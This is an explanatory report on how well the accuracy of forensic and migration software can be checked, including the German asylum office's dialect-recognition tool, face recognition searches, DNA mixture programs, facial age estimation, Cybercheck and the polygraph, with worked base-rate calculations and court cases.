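
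### Dialects and training recordings

DIAS covers five large Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. In 2022 the government also planned a Kurdish model, but Verfassungsblog's June 2026 list does not include one.

BAMF bought most of the training recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a speech archive at the University of Pennsylvania, and a small part from Clickworker, a company that pays people online for small tasks. It also trained the Arabic models on its own anonymised recordings. As of 2022 there were 6,680 recordings for Levantine Arabic, 1,968 for Egyptian, 1,823 for Maghrebi, 1,812 for Gulf and 1,158 for Iraqi. Farsi had 1,759 and Dari only 614.

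The software maker supplied models of 19 other languages so that DIAS can distinguish the dialects of interest from everything else. The journalist Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, quotes Nicolas Chevreux, an adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans, as saying that some of the reports even mention Vietnamese. This may be because Vietnamese is one of the 19. Chevreux believes it is a gross mistake, and it would be if Vietnamese made up a large share of the result for an Afghan, but a few per cent would be harmless noise.

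BAMF added Pashto, Dari and Farsi to the software in July 2022, then stopped testing people whose first language is Pashto in April 2023. According to the Deutscher Bundestag document of November 2026, BAMF said it wanted to speed up procedures because so many Afghans were applying. The members of parliament who asked about this were surprised, since BAMF presents the tool as making its officers' work easier. Accuracy does not seem to have been the reason, because the software had done better on Pashto than on Dari and Farsi, which BAMF kept.

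### The official recognition rates

| Year | Languages | Recognition rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Arabic dialects | about 80% | Bundesregierung |
| 2022 | Arabic dialects | about 85% | Bundesregierung |
| 2022 | Dari and Farsi | 73.07% | Bundesregierung |
| 2022 | Pashto | 77.7% | Bundesregierung |
| 2023 | Arabic dialects | about 87% | Bundesregierung |
| 2026 | Dialects in general | up to 85% | Verfassungsblog |

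Manzotti gives 75% for languages other than Arabic, about the average of the two rates for 2022. The government credits the improvements in Arabic to new training in 2021 and 2023. Verfassungsblog does not explain why the latest figure is lower than the one for 2023, and the words "up to" may be imprecise.

The government disclosed little about the tests behind these rates. In 2022 and 2023 it wrote only that BAMF measures the rate for Arabic in "overall tests". It did not give the number of speakers, where they came from, or separate rates for the five dialects, although members of parliament had asked for error rates by dialect. It also didn't say whether the tests reused any recordings from training, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

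The mix of speakers matters because Levantine makes up half of the Arabic training recordings. If the test had the same mix, a program that answered "Levantine" every time would score 50%. DIAS scored 85%, but it could have done so by being very good at Levantine and mediocre at Iraqi.

It is also unclear how accurately the training recordings are labelled. According to a Verfassungsblog article, BAMF says that trained linguists check the quality of the training data in a "tagging procedure", and that the last proper check was in 2023. For recordings bought from an archive, the speakers' own accounts of their backgrounds are probably decent labels, since they had no reason to lie. For BAMF's own recordings, the label might come from a linguist's judgement, the applicant's claim or BAMF's decision. Each of these can be wrong, and anonymising the recordings makes the labels hard to check later.

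In 2022 BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment of DIAS because, according to its letter, applicants might learn how the software works and practise the sounds and sentence patterns of a more favourable country of origin. That is a fair reason to keep some technical details secret, but it is hard to see how reading that the test included 200 Iraqis and that DIAS misclassified 40 of them would help an applicant do this.

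### The Nuremberg evaluation

The government said it expected evaluation results in the second quarter of 2018, but four years later BAMF wrote that an evaluation was "still planned". Tobias Bocklet of the technical university in Nuremberg (TH Nürnberg) began studying the software, DIAS, at the end of 2023. At a BAMF event in June 2024, he reported that DIAS identifies the dialect correctly in 86% of cases, compared with just under 77% for human experts, according to Mrkaja. The university's white paper on the results still has no publication date, according to Verfassungsblog.

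The comparison with experts is the most interesting evidence in DIAS's favour, because the alternative to software is often a person listening to the speaker. But the comparison is less informative if the experts heard only two minutes of somebody describing a picture, since they normally rely on a long interview. The professionals in the York experiment had a similar limitation.

To score the experts at 77%, the study must have used a more reliable answer than theirs for each recording, but the white paper doesn't make clear where those answers came from. If they came from firm records of where each speaker grew up, the study would be close to the known-answer test that LADO never had. But if they came from the same collections that BAMF used for training, the software would have had an advantage, because it had already learned how those collections sort speakers into dialects.

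BAMF, Germany's migration office, does not seem to find out in its daily work how accurate its dialect software is. In 2018 the German government listed spot checks of the software's results among its quality controls, but in 2022 BAMF wrote that native speakers and linguists do not recheck the results.

### What 85% means for 1,000 applicants

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people without papers claim the same origin, and 900 of them are telling the truth. Suppose also that the software correctly classifies 85% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones. It then contradicts 15% of the 900 truthful people, which is 135, and 85% of the 100 untruthful ones, which is 85. Of the 220 people it contradicts, 135, or 61%, are telling the truth.

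The result is very different if only 500 of the 1,000 are truthful.

| | 900 truthful | 500 truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful people contradicted | 135 | 75 |
| Untruthful people contradicted | 85 | 425 |
| All contradictions | 220 | 500 |
| Share of contradictions that are wrong | 61% | 15% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. An officer who sees a contradiction needs to know which column is closer to reality, but can't work that out from the recognition rate.

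According to the German federal government, 22% of DIAS reports in 2022 did not support the applicant's account. This happens to match the first column's 220 out of 1,000. The official figure is compatible with most contradictions being false alarms, but it doesn't prove that 90% of applicants were truthful. It would also have been 22% if they had all told the truth and the software had been wrong 22% of the time.

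Other official figures show that the software cannot be equally accurate for everyone. If it wrongly contradicted 15% of truthful Moroccans, it would contradict at least 15% of all people claiming to be Moroccan, however many of them were honest. It actually contradicted 10.9% of them in 2020, 4.5% in 2021 and 3.0% in the first half of 2022. Over the same period, it contradicted between 27% and 31% of people claiming to be Syrian. DIAS probably recognises Maghrebi speech, which sounds very different from the Arabic of the Middle East, with well over 85% accuracy. The Syrian figure could mean that more people falsely claim to be Syrian, that the software makes more mistakes with Syrians, or both.

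The example also overstates how well the software works, because it assumes that DIAS can catch any false claim. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories as well as in Syria, so a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian will normally get a report that supports him. If 50 of the 100 untruthful people were Levantine speakers like him, DIAS would contradict only about 8 of them, by getting their dialect wrong, and about 42 of the other 50. It would still contradict 135 truthful people, so about 73% of the contradictions would be wrong.

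### What "85% Gulf, 10% Levantine" assumes

To state the probability of a dialect, a program has to start from some assumption about how common each dialect is. In general form the calculation is:

chance of Gulf = (fit to Gulf × starting share of Gulf) ÷ (the same product, added up over every dialect in the model)

"Fit" here means how likely a speaker of that dialect would be to produce such a recording. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 answer gives the starting shares that DIAS uses.

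The choice makes a large difference to the woman from Damascus. The earlier likelihood ratio of 8.5 in favour of Gulf holds only if DIAS starts from equal shares. But a program trained on BAMF's recordings might start from their proportions, which are 3.7 Levantine recordings for every Gulf one. The same printout would then mean that her speech fits Gulf about 31 times as well as Levantine, because the program would have favoured Gulf despite starting with odds of 3.7 to 1 for Levantine.

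With the same invented twenty-to-one ratio, the chance that she speaks Gulf Arabic would then be 61% instead of about 30%. An officer can't tell from the report which figure is right.

The calculation also assumes that her dialect is in the model. The percentages have to add up to 100, so if a speaker's dialect is missing, the software still divides them among the dialects it has, unless it labels the speech "other dialect". Sudanese Arabic, for example, has no model of its own. For people who said they were Sudanese, 36% of reports did not support their claim in 2020, 46% in 2021 and 71% in the first half of 2022.

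Even more strangely, the share of unsupportive reports for Yemenis rose from 9% in 2021 to 72% in the first half of 2022. It's hard to believe that Yemeni applicants became eight times as likely to lie within a year. The groups were probably tiny, since as few as 17 Sudanese and 18 Yemenis would give exactly these percentages for 2022. Staff also enter the results by hand, and the government later warned that such figures have limited reliability. The retraining of the models in 2021 may also have contributed. Whatever the reason, an officer in 2022 would have been wrong to trust the software as much for a Yemeni as for a Moroccan.

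### Border regions, mixed speech and long migration

Even a perfect classifier of these dialects would mislead an officer about some truthful people. The Arabic of Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, for example, is close to Iraqi Arabic, so a correct result for someone from there might be "Iraqi". A BAMF decision-maker told the sociologist Stephan Scheel that people on both sides of the Jordanian border near Daraa, in southern Syria, speak the same dialect, so the software cannot confirm that someone is from the Syrian side. When Mrkaja was writing, Syrians received refugee status while Jordan counted as a safe country, so the outcome for these applicants depended on which side of the border they came from.

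Mark Liberman, who directs the archive that sold BAMF most of its recordings, doubts that the software's dialect categories are sound. Languages and dialects have no clear boundaries, he told Mrkaja, and many people mix several varieties when they talk. He would want a well-documented quantitative evaluation before believing that the software can sort people into precisely defined dialects. He is even more doubtful about Farsi, Dari and Pashto. Though he says he is no expert on them, he calls drawing clear lines between them "probably pretty much hopeless" in AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*.

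In a test on Dari and Farsi, the software was right about 73% of speakers, so it evidently picks up some real difference between the two. It was still wrong about more than one speaker in four, and the test may have left out the people who are hardest to place.

The percentages are also easy to misread when a person mixes dialects. A result of 60% Levantine and 40% Iraqi could reflect uncertainty about which of the two she speaks, or she could speak a mixture because her mother is Syrian and her father is Iraqi. The officer might treat the first case as a weak result and the second as a fairly good description of her family, but the printout would look the same in both.

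Members of parliament asked the German government how the software allows for changes in people's language skills over a lifetime. The government replied in 2018 that the skills a person has acquired are irrelevant because DIAS focuses on phonetics. This is partly convincing, since a Syrian who picks up a few Egyptian words in Cairo will often keep her Syrian vowels. But accents change too, especially in people who move as children. An Afghan who grew up as a refugee in Tehran may well sound Iranian, and no improvement to the software would fix this, because "Farsi" would be the correct classification of his speech.

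### The BAMF's defence

BAMF and the government reply to all of these criticisms in much the same way, saying that the result is only a hint to help officers prepare their questions, not proof. If it contradicts an applicant's account, the officer must raise this in the interview and let her respond. For the same reason, BAMF denies that DIAS has an "error rate". It argues that a hint cannot be wrong in the way a decision can.

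The argument has some merit. In the example with 900 truthful applicants, a contradiction raises the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 39%, which is a good reason to ask a few more questions. No one has to be refused because of it, and the software is useful if the interview then distinguishes the 135 truthful people from the 85 others.

Even if the software's result is only a hint, officers need to know how often it is wrong to decide how seriously to take it. An officer who believes that a result contradicting the applicant's claimed origin is 85% reliable will go into the interview expecting a lie. Manzotti finds it hard to believe that a result in the file before the interview does not prejudice the interviewer. The interview questions are also a weak check on it. A woman who left Damascus at nine may struggle to name its streets, and her hesitation would seem to confirm the software's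 result.

A separate report by a linguist could catch some of these errors, but such reports are rare. Outside experts wrote 454 reports ordered in 2017. The government does not count how many reports followed the 29,632 uses of DIAS in 2022.

### The European plan

Other countries have shown interest in DIAS. BAMF proposed a European pilot project in 2020, and by 2022 it was discussing shared language analysis with Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Lithuania, Greece, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The project tested how countries could exchange recordings, and BAMF sent anonymised samples to the Netherlands for linguists to examine. BAMF also demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not let other countries use it.

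In a 2023 strategy, the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) proposed a more ambitious system, a common platform with an AI tool that first identifies an applicant's language and a shared pool of human analysts as the second stage. The agency described the German system as "providing fast and reliable assessment", although TH Nürnberg had barely started evaluating it, if at all. Under the ten-year plan, the agency would first coordinate the member states and agree on standards, and would build the tool only after a change to its legal mandate. When Manzotti wrote about the plan in 2024, the strategy was the only official document on it available to the public. According to Verfassungsblog, Germany was still the only country using such software in June 2026.

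Manzotti expects that border authorities would use the tool during screening, the short check of new arrivals before their asylum procedure. They have seven days to screen someone at the border and three days inland, which leaves little time for a second opinion from the pool of analysts. The outcome can determine whether someone goes into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. An applicant can have the authorities note that she disputes the nationality on her form, but the screening continues.

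DIAS's best results are for Arabic, but a shared European tool would presumably also need to cover languages such as Somali and Tigrinya. A rate measured in Germany would be a poor guide for those languages, and the share of truthful applicants may differ from one border to another. Each country would therefore need its own version of the 1,000-person calculation, based on tests with speakers like those who arrive there.

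## Are face matching, DNA software and age estimation easier to check?

A proper test of DIAS, Germany's dialect software, would need recordings of people who are like the applicants and whose upbringing is beyond doubt, and these are hard to find. Known answers are easier to get for face matching and DNA software. If police have booked the same man twice, they have two photographs of his face, and fingerprints can confirm that both show him. A laboratory can mix two volunteers' blood and know whose DNA is in the sample. But a test on clean mugshots or fresh blood may not show how well the software works on a blurred still from a shop camera or a trace of DNA on a door handle.

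### One photograph against one, or against millions

A face recognition program reduces each photograph to a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more true ones.

An airport gate compares a traveller one-to-one with her passport photograph. Police more often have a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, and run a database search, which compares the probe with every stored photograph.

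The US standards institute, NIST, tests both tasks with photographs of known people. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported on the one-to-one results of March 2026, which covered more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID's algorithm ranked slightly above the middle. In its best category, it failed to match 1.08% of true pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched one in a million pairs of different people.

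One in a million is negligible for a single traveller, but in a search it applies to every stored photograph. If f is the false match rate for one pair and N is the number of photographs, and the comparisons are independent, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| Photographs searched | Expected false matches at one in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
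| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

This is a simplification, because some faces resemble each other more than others. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the number of people in the probe's own demographic group matters most. Doubling the number of men in a database barely affects a search for a woman.

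Operators can compensate with a stricter threshold. According to Biometric Update, NIST's search test sets the threshold so that three in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database still produce a match. It also reported that in 2025 the best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.07% of the people who were in a database of 12 million mugshots. No published error rate for dialect software is nearly that low.

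### What changes in a police search

Police often search without a threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls this "investigation", and calls a search with a threshold "identification". An investigative search returns the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person, so NIST's figure of three in 1,000 does not apply.

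*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) used computer-generated faces, so the researchers knew every right answer. They blurred, darkened, turned or shrank the pictures and searched for each one in a database of 167 faces. The program missed more true matches as blur increased and resolution fell. False matches were most common near the original quality, probably because a badly blurred face no longer looks much like anybody's. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

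The drop in false matches depends on the threshold the experimenters kept. Without one, a search with a blurred image would still return a full list of candidates, and the right person would more often be missing from it. In real cases the still and the mugshot also come from different days and cameras, which the experiment did not reproduce, and its 167 faces are far fewer than a police database holds. Cuellar and her colleagues still think face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. That may well be true of the algorithm, but in an investigation a person then chooses from its list.

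The search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan covered 49 million photographs. The examiner looked through 243 candidates and chose the one the algorithm had ranked ninth. Argueta and colleagues also cite an experiment in which professional examiners, shown the eight closest passport photographs from more than a million, were right only about 70% of the time.

A better algorithm can make the examiner's job harder. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, collected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They asked 801 untrained people to rate how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The reviewers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those that had passed a strict threshold, because only pairs that look very alike pass one. They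 were also better at spotting some algorithms' errors than others'. Nobody told them that a computer had declared a match, so an officer who knows this might do worse.

Witnesses have a similar problem. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a man's face, then showed them six photographs one at a time. In most line-ups the man was absent, replaced by the closest lookalike that a face recognition program had found in a database. Students picked the lookalike in 8% of line-ups when the database held 500 photographs and in 20% when it held 24,000.

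The experiment used only eight men's faces, all Black, so one unusually good lookalike could have influenced the result. But the explanation is convincing. The other five photographs in a line-up show people who police know are innocent and who look only moderately like the culprit. Face recognition adds someone chosen, perhaps from millions, for looking like him. If the witness then points to that person, police may treat this as independent confirmation, although the witness is mostly reacting to the same resemblance that the software detected. Indiana now forbids line-ups that include a suspect found by face recognition unless police have other evidence against that person.

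### The Arteaga case and the wrongful arrests

In November 2019 a man with a handgun robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts searched for a face match using a still from the security footage, found none and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives sent the footage to the New York City police instead. A detective there made a new still, searched the city's databases and offered a mugshot of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees picked him out of separate sets of six photographs, although one of the employees had not been in the shop during the robbery.

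Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, its source code (the text of the program), its error rates and any edits to the probe. Prosecutors supplied two, including the lists of the ten closest candidates. The trial judge refused the rest because the software had only supplied a photograph for the line-up, and the witnesses had made the identification. The New Jersey Appellate Division overturned that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). It reasoned that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the real culprit would not have been among the witnesses' choices.

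According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), prosecutors then said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had happened in another state. Arteaga had always denied the robbery and said he had been with relatives in New York State. After nearly four years in jail, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Anyone compiling a data set of police searches would probably label his case a correct match, though nobody ever tested whether it was.

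The New Jersey Supreme Court has since narrowed the ruling. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), it rejected the thirteen items as a fixed checklist. Prosecutors must identify the software and its operator, provide publicly available error rates, and hand over the probe and the resulting matches. The defence gets the source code only if it shows a particular need for it.

That murder case shows why the basic items matter. Police had taken the probe photograph from a suspect's Instagram profile. In one search Miles ranked eighth among ten candidates, so seven pictures resembled the probe more closely than his. In the other, photographs of him filled the top five places. It is unclear where the results came from, or whether the two searches used different databases or software. A jury that saw only the second list would think the match much stronger than one that saw only the first.

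The scores on such lists are easy to misread. Police arrested a Florida man after a "93 percent match" with security footage, but prosecutors never charged him, according to Biometric Update. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the Miles case, explained that similarity scores depend on the algorithm and are not statistical confidence in the usual sense. So, as with the dialect software's percentages, a 93% match doesn't mean a 93% chance that the man is the culprit.

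Nobody knows how many people US police have wrongly arrested after a false face match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia lists at least fourteen people, including Ms Williams, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon as the fifteenth.

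These are minimum figures, because a case is counted only if the truth comes out. For example, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the woman in the footage was not. A wrongly arrested person who differs less obviously from the suspect, or who pleads guilty, may never be counted. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed from searches.

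### How DNA software compares two hypotheses

A forensic laboratory usually reads a person's DNA at about twenty places, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, one from each parent, which analysts label with numbers such as 16 and 17. A machine draws a chart with a peak for each variant. When a sample contains DNA from several people, their peaks overlap, and a small peak may be a trace of somebody's DNA or noise.

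Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele help interpret these mixtures. An analyst decides how many people contributed and gives the program two hypotheses. For a mixture of two people, the hypotheses might be that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, or that it came from two unknown people. The program tries many possible combinations of variants, predicts the chart each would produce, and gives more weight to those that fit the real chart well. It then reports the likelihood ratio of the chart under the two hypotheses.

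Suppose at one locus the minor contributor clearly has variants 16 and 17, and so does the suspect. If 10% of the variants in the population are 16s and 20% are 17s, a random person has this pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 4%. If the suspect is the minor contributor, the pair is certain to appear, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Since the loci are roughly independent, the program multiplies their ratios, and six loci like this one give a combined ratio of about 244 million.

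Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures they made themselves, because they know whose DNA each one contains. They can check the results for those people and for any number of people whose DNA is absent. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court cited a study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. STRmix's results correctly counted against their presence 99.1% of the time. No agency has tested language analysis on a similar scale.

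Samples from crime scenes are often harder to interpret than laboratory samples. The DNA may have broken down in the sun, or the sample may contain only a few cells. The contributors may be brothers, who share many variants. In a laboratory test the analyst can also know how many people contributed, but in a real case she has to estimate the number from the chart.

NIST's review *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, published as a draft in 2021 and in final form in 2024, concluded that there was not enough public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods are, including the software. Laboratories had run many tests but kept much of the detail private. Unlike the asylum offices, they can test on samples whose answers are known, but outsiders often can't see how hard those samples were.

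### Two programs and one sample

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a US federal criminal case in which experts ran STRmix and TrueAllele on the same evidence. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million.

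Thompson traced the gap to several fairly small differences, such as how high a peak must be to count and what share of the DNA each program assigned to each person. These differences compound quickly because each program multiplies the ratios across loci. The two results are at least 50,000 times apart (1.2 million ÷ 24), but an average difference of about 1.7 times at each of twenty loci is enough to produce that gap.

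The case shows that a very large likelihood ratio can depend heavily on the assumptions of the people who wrote the program. An expert who reports "1.2 million" without mentioning this gives a false impression of precision. The case doesn't show which program was closer to the truth. To learn which one handles such samples better, testers would need many mixtures from known people, with equally little DNA in them.

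### The fights over source code

Defence lawyers have often asked to see the code, and companies usually reply that it is a trade secret. A California appeals court accepted this argument for TrueAllele in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). New Jersey's appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), where TrueAllele had linked the defendant to a murder. Under that ruling, a company that wants secrecy must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a particular need for the code, and a judge considers how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it and whether a protective order could keep the code confidential. The Miles court has now applied this test to face recognition.

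Reading the code can reveal problems that testing misses. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to give the defence the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The laboratory had tested the program on known mixtures before using it, but the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations without alerting the user.

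A reviewer who reads every line of a program's code can't tell how often it gives a wrong answer. Finding that out requires testing it on cases where the right answer is known. The face recognition programs that do best in NIST's trials would be almost impossible to judge by reading their code, because what they have learned is stored in millions of numbers. For these programs, error rates and the details of the particular search are probably more useful to a defendant than the code.

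### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

When a young person without papers arrives in Britain and says he is 16, a border official may have to judge his age by looking at him. Home Office policy is to treat him as an adult if his appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest that he is significantly over 18. If he is treated as an adult, he may have to share a room with men he doesn't know instead of going into the care of a local council.

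In July 2025 the British government told Parliament that it planned to use facial age estimation, which it described as quicker and cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans. The software learns from millions of photographs of people of known age, then estimates a person's age from their face. If further testing went well, the software could become part of the age assessment system during 2026.

In 2024, NIST published a test of six age estimation programs on about 11.5 million photographs from US government files. On visa photographs the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a similar test in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and they also varied with age, image quality and region of birth.

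An average error of about three years is large when the question is whether someone is under 18. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with no general tendency to guess too high or too low. For someone who has just turned 17, the program would estimate 18 or over about 40% of the time. If the average error for teenagers were only 1.5 years, it would still do so about 30% of the time. If the Home Office treated only people with estimates of 21 or more as adults, an average error of 3.1 years would still lead it to treat about 15% of those who have just turned 17 as adults, and many 19-year-olds as children.

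The assumption that the program is equally likely to guess too high or too low is the weakest part of this calculation. If it guesses two years too high on average for a particular group, the chance that a 17-year-old in that group gets an estimate of 21 or more doubles to about 30%. Months of travel, hunger and sun might make people look that much older. A tester could measure this error only by photographing people from the group whose real ages are certain.

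Those labels are usually missing for age-disputed applicants, because an official has little reason to dispute the age of a boy with a reliable birth certificate. Many of these applicants come from places where families often do not register births, and some may not know their own date of birth. The people in visa photographs have passports, so even if a program's average error on their photographs were very small, we would learn little from it about how well the program estimates the age of an Afghan teenager who has just crossed the Channel.

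Official decisions don't reliably establish a person's true age. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, collected figures from local councils for the 18 months from January 2022. Councils had judged more than 1,300 people to be children after the Home Office treated them as adults. The councils had more time and trained social workers, so they were probably right more often, but they too were estimating. Training a program on either set of decisions would teach it to reproduce them, and testing it on them would measure its agreement with whoever made them.

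### Cybercheck

The Canadian company Global Intelligence promised that its Cybercheck software could place a suspect at the scene of a crime. According to the company's founder, Adam Mosher, the software searches public internet sources, builds a profile of the suspect's online accounts and devices, and works out when a phone was near a wireless network at the scene. Police forces in the United States used it in many cases, including murders.

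Mosher claimed that Cybercheck was more than 90% accurate. NBC News reported in 2024 that a New York judge had barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or generally accepted. An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck report after Mosher refused to disclose the method. *Wired* reported that in an Akron murder case, Cybercheck first placed the suspect's phone at the scene on a date eighteen days after the shooting. A second report was identical except that it gave the correct date.

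A phone's location is easy to establish, unlike where an asylum seeker grew up or a teenager's date of birth. The company behind Cybercheck could have asked fifty volunteers to carry phones around a city for a week with GPS logging on, then compared the software's reports with the logs. This would have shown how often the software put a phone somewhere it had never been. That is the figure a defendant most needs, and the claim of 90% accuracy doesn't include it.

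## Can software that judges truthfulness be validated?

Researchers could have measured how often Cybercheck put a phone in the wrong place by giving fifty volunteers GPS loggers. Testing a tool that judges honesty is harder, because a researcher has to know both what happened and what each speaker believed about it, and a logger can't record beliefs. Suppose an asylum seeker's uncle tells her that a militia burned down her house, and she believes him and repeats it. If the fire was an accident, her statement is false even though she is being honest.

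Researchers can know who is lying by telling volunteers to lie, but those volunteers lose almost nothing if caught. In real cases, such as those of suspects and asylum seekers, a great deal may be at stake, but the examiner seldom learns who lied. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from the polygraph, which is much older than the software.

### The polygraph in the laboratory and in real cases

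A US court rejected an early lie detector in *Frye v. United States* in 1923. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. In the most common version, the comparison question test, the examiner mixes questions about the crime with vaguer ones that almost everybody answers dishonestly or uneasily, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" A guilty person should react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the vague ones.

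But an innocent person may also react strongly to questions about the crime, because being accused is frightening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists advising the US government, cites evidence that this may happen to truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups or whom others already think guilty. An asylum seeker whose story an officer doubts may well fit both descriptions.

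The committee examined 194 studies, of which 57 met its minimum standards and gave usable figures. These supplied 52 sets of laboratory results and seven sets from real criminal cases. The committee gave each set an accuracy index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in real cases.

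The share of correct verdicts depends not only on the accuracy index but also on how strict the examiner is and how many of the people tested are lying, so an index of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of verdicts are right. Results also differed between studies. With the threshold set so that about 10% of truthful people failed, the test caught 43% of the liars in some laboratory studies and all of them in others.

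The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident work "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least on people who haven't trained to beat them. It thought accuracy in practice was almost certainly lower than the studies suggested. Laboratories test people soon after a simple, staged event, while in real cases the examiner has usually read the file and may expect a certain result. The committee couldn't tell whether higher stakes would improve accuracy. Fear of being caught might make liars react more, but fear of being disbelieved might do the same to truthful people. Only one laboratory study used stakes that mattered outside the test room, and it was too small to settle the question.

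The US government mainly wanted to know about screening its own staff for spies. The committee calculated the results of testing 10,000 employees, including ten spies, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
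| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

False asylum claims are surely more common than spies in a government laboratory, so an asylum office would wrongly flag fewer people for each false claim it caught. But the committee's advice applies there too. If agencies screen people with the polygraph at all, it said, a failed test should only start an investigation. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way because they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with. No such test exists to follow a polygraph, and an asylum office can only interview the person again.

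### How confessions make a test look better

Suppose 100 guilty people take a polygraph test and 70 fail. Police interrogate only those 70, and 30 confess. A researcher later measures the test's accuracy using only people whose guilt is certain, the 30 who confessed. All 30 failed the test, so it appears to catch 100% of guilty people when it actually catches 70%.

In practice a few people who pass also confess. The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail confess and 10% of those who pass do, the researcher has 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. The test then seems to catch 60 out of 70, or 86%, although the true figure is 67%. In general:

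apparent detection rate = (d × a) ÷ (d × a + (1 − d) × b)

Here d is the true detection rate, a is the share of flagged guilty people who confess, and b is the share of unflagged guilty people who confess. With the same confession rates, a coin toss would score 75%.

The same selection can hide errors about innocent people. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, use a thought experiment to argue that a test no better than chance could look very accurate in a study. This could happen if police test suspects one at a time and stop at the first who fails. If that person is guilty and confesses, the confession confirms the failed test and clears everybody tested earlier, all of whom passed. If that person is innocent and doesn't confess, nobody learns the truth and the case never enters the study. Even a coin toss would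 then appear to classify every guilty and innocent person in the study correctly.

False confessions make this worse, because an innocent person who fails the test and then confesses under interrogation counts as a success for the machine. A review described in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* found that, in experiments, accusatory questioning produced more false confessions than questioning aimed at gathering information, though the samples were small.

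Supporters of the polygraph have looked for the bias in real data. *Does confession criterion case selection inflate polygraph accuracy* compared guilty people in a large US government programme who had confessed with others who were caught by other means, and found no difference in their scores. This suggests that confessors don't have unusually clear charts. But it rules out the bias only if the other evidence was independent of the polygraph, and investigators probably look harder for evidence against someone who has failed.

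The same problem occurs outside polygraph testing. Medical researchers call it verification bias, and can sometimes correct for it statistically if they know how doctors chose which patients to check. An asylum office that questions people harder after a credibility alert will find most of the lies it detects among the people flagged, regardless of the software's accuracy.

### What changed after 2003

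Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the next fifteen years of research and concluded that its quality had hardly improved and that the test's error rate was still unknown.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) disagree in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They combined 138 sets of results, 43% of which were too recent for the 2003 review. Their main measure, the correlation between the truth and the test result, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.69 overall, 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in real cases. In eleven typical studies, 86% of the verdicts were right, excluding inconclusive tests. Since accuracy rose with the stakes, they argue that critics are wrong to dismiss laboratory results as artificial.

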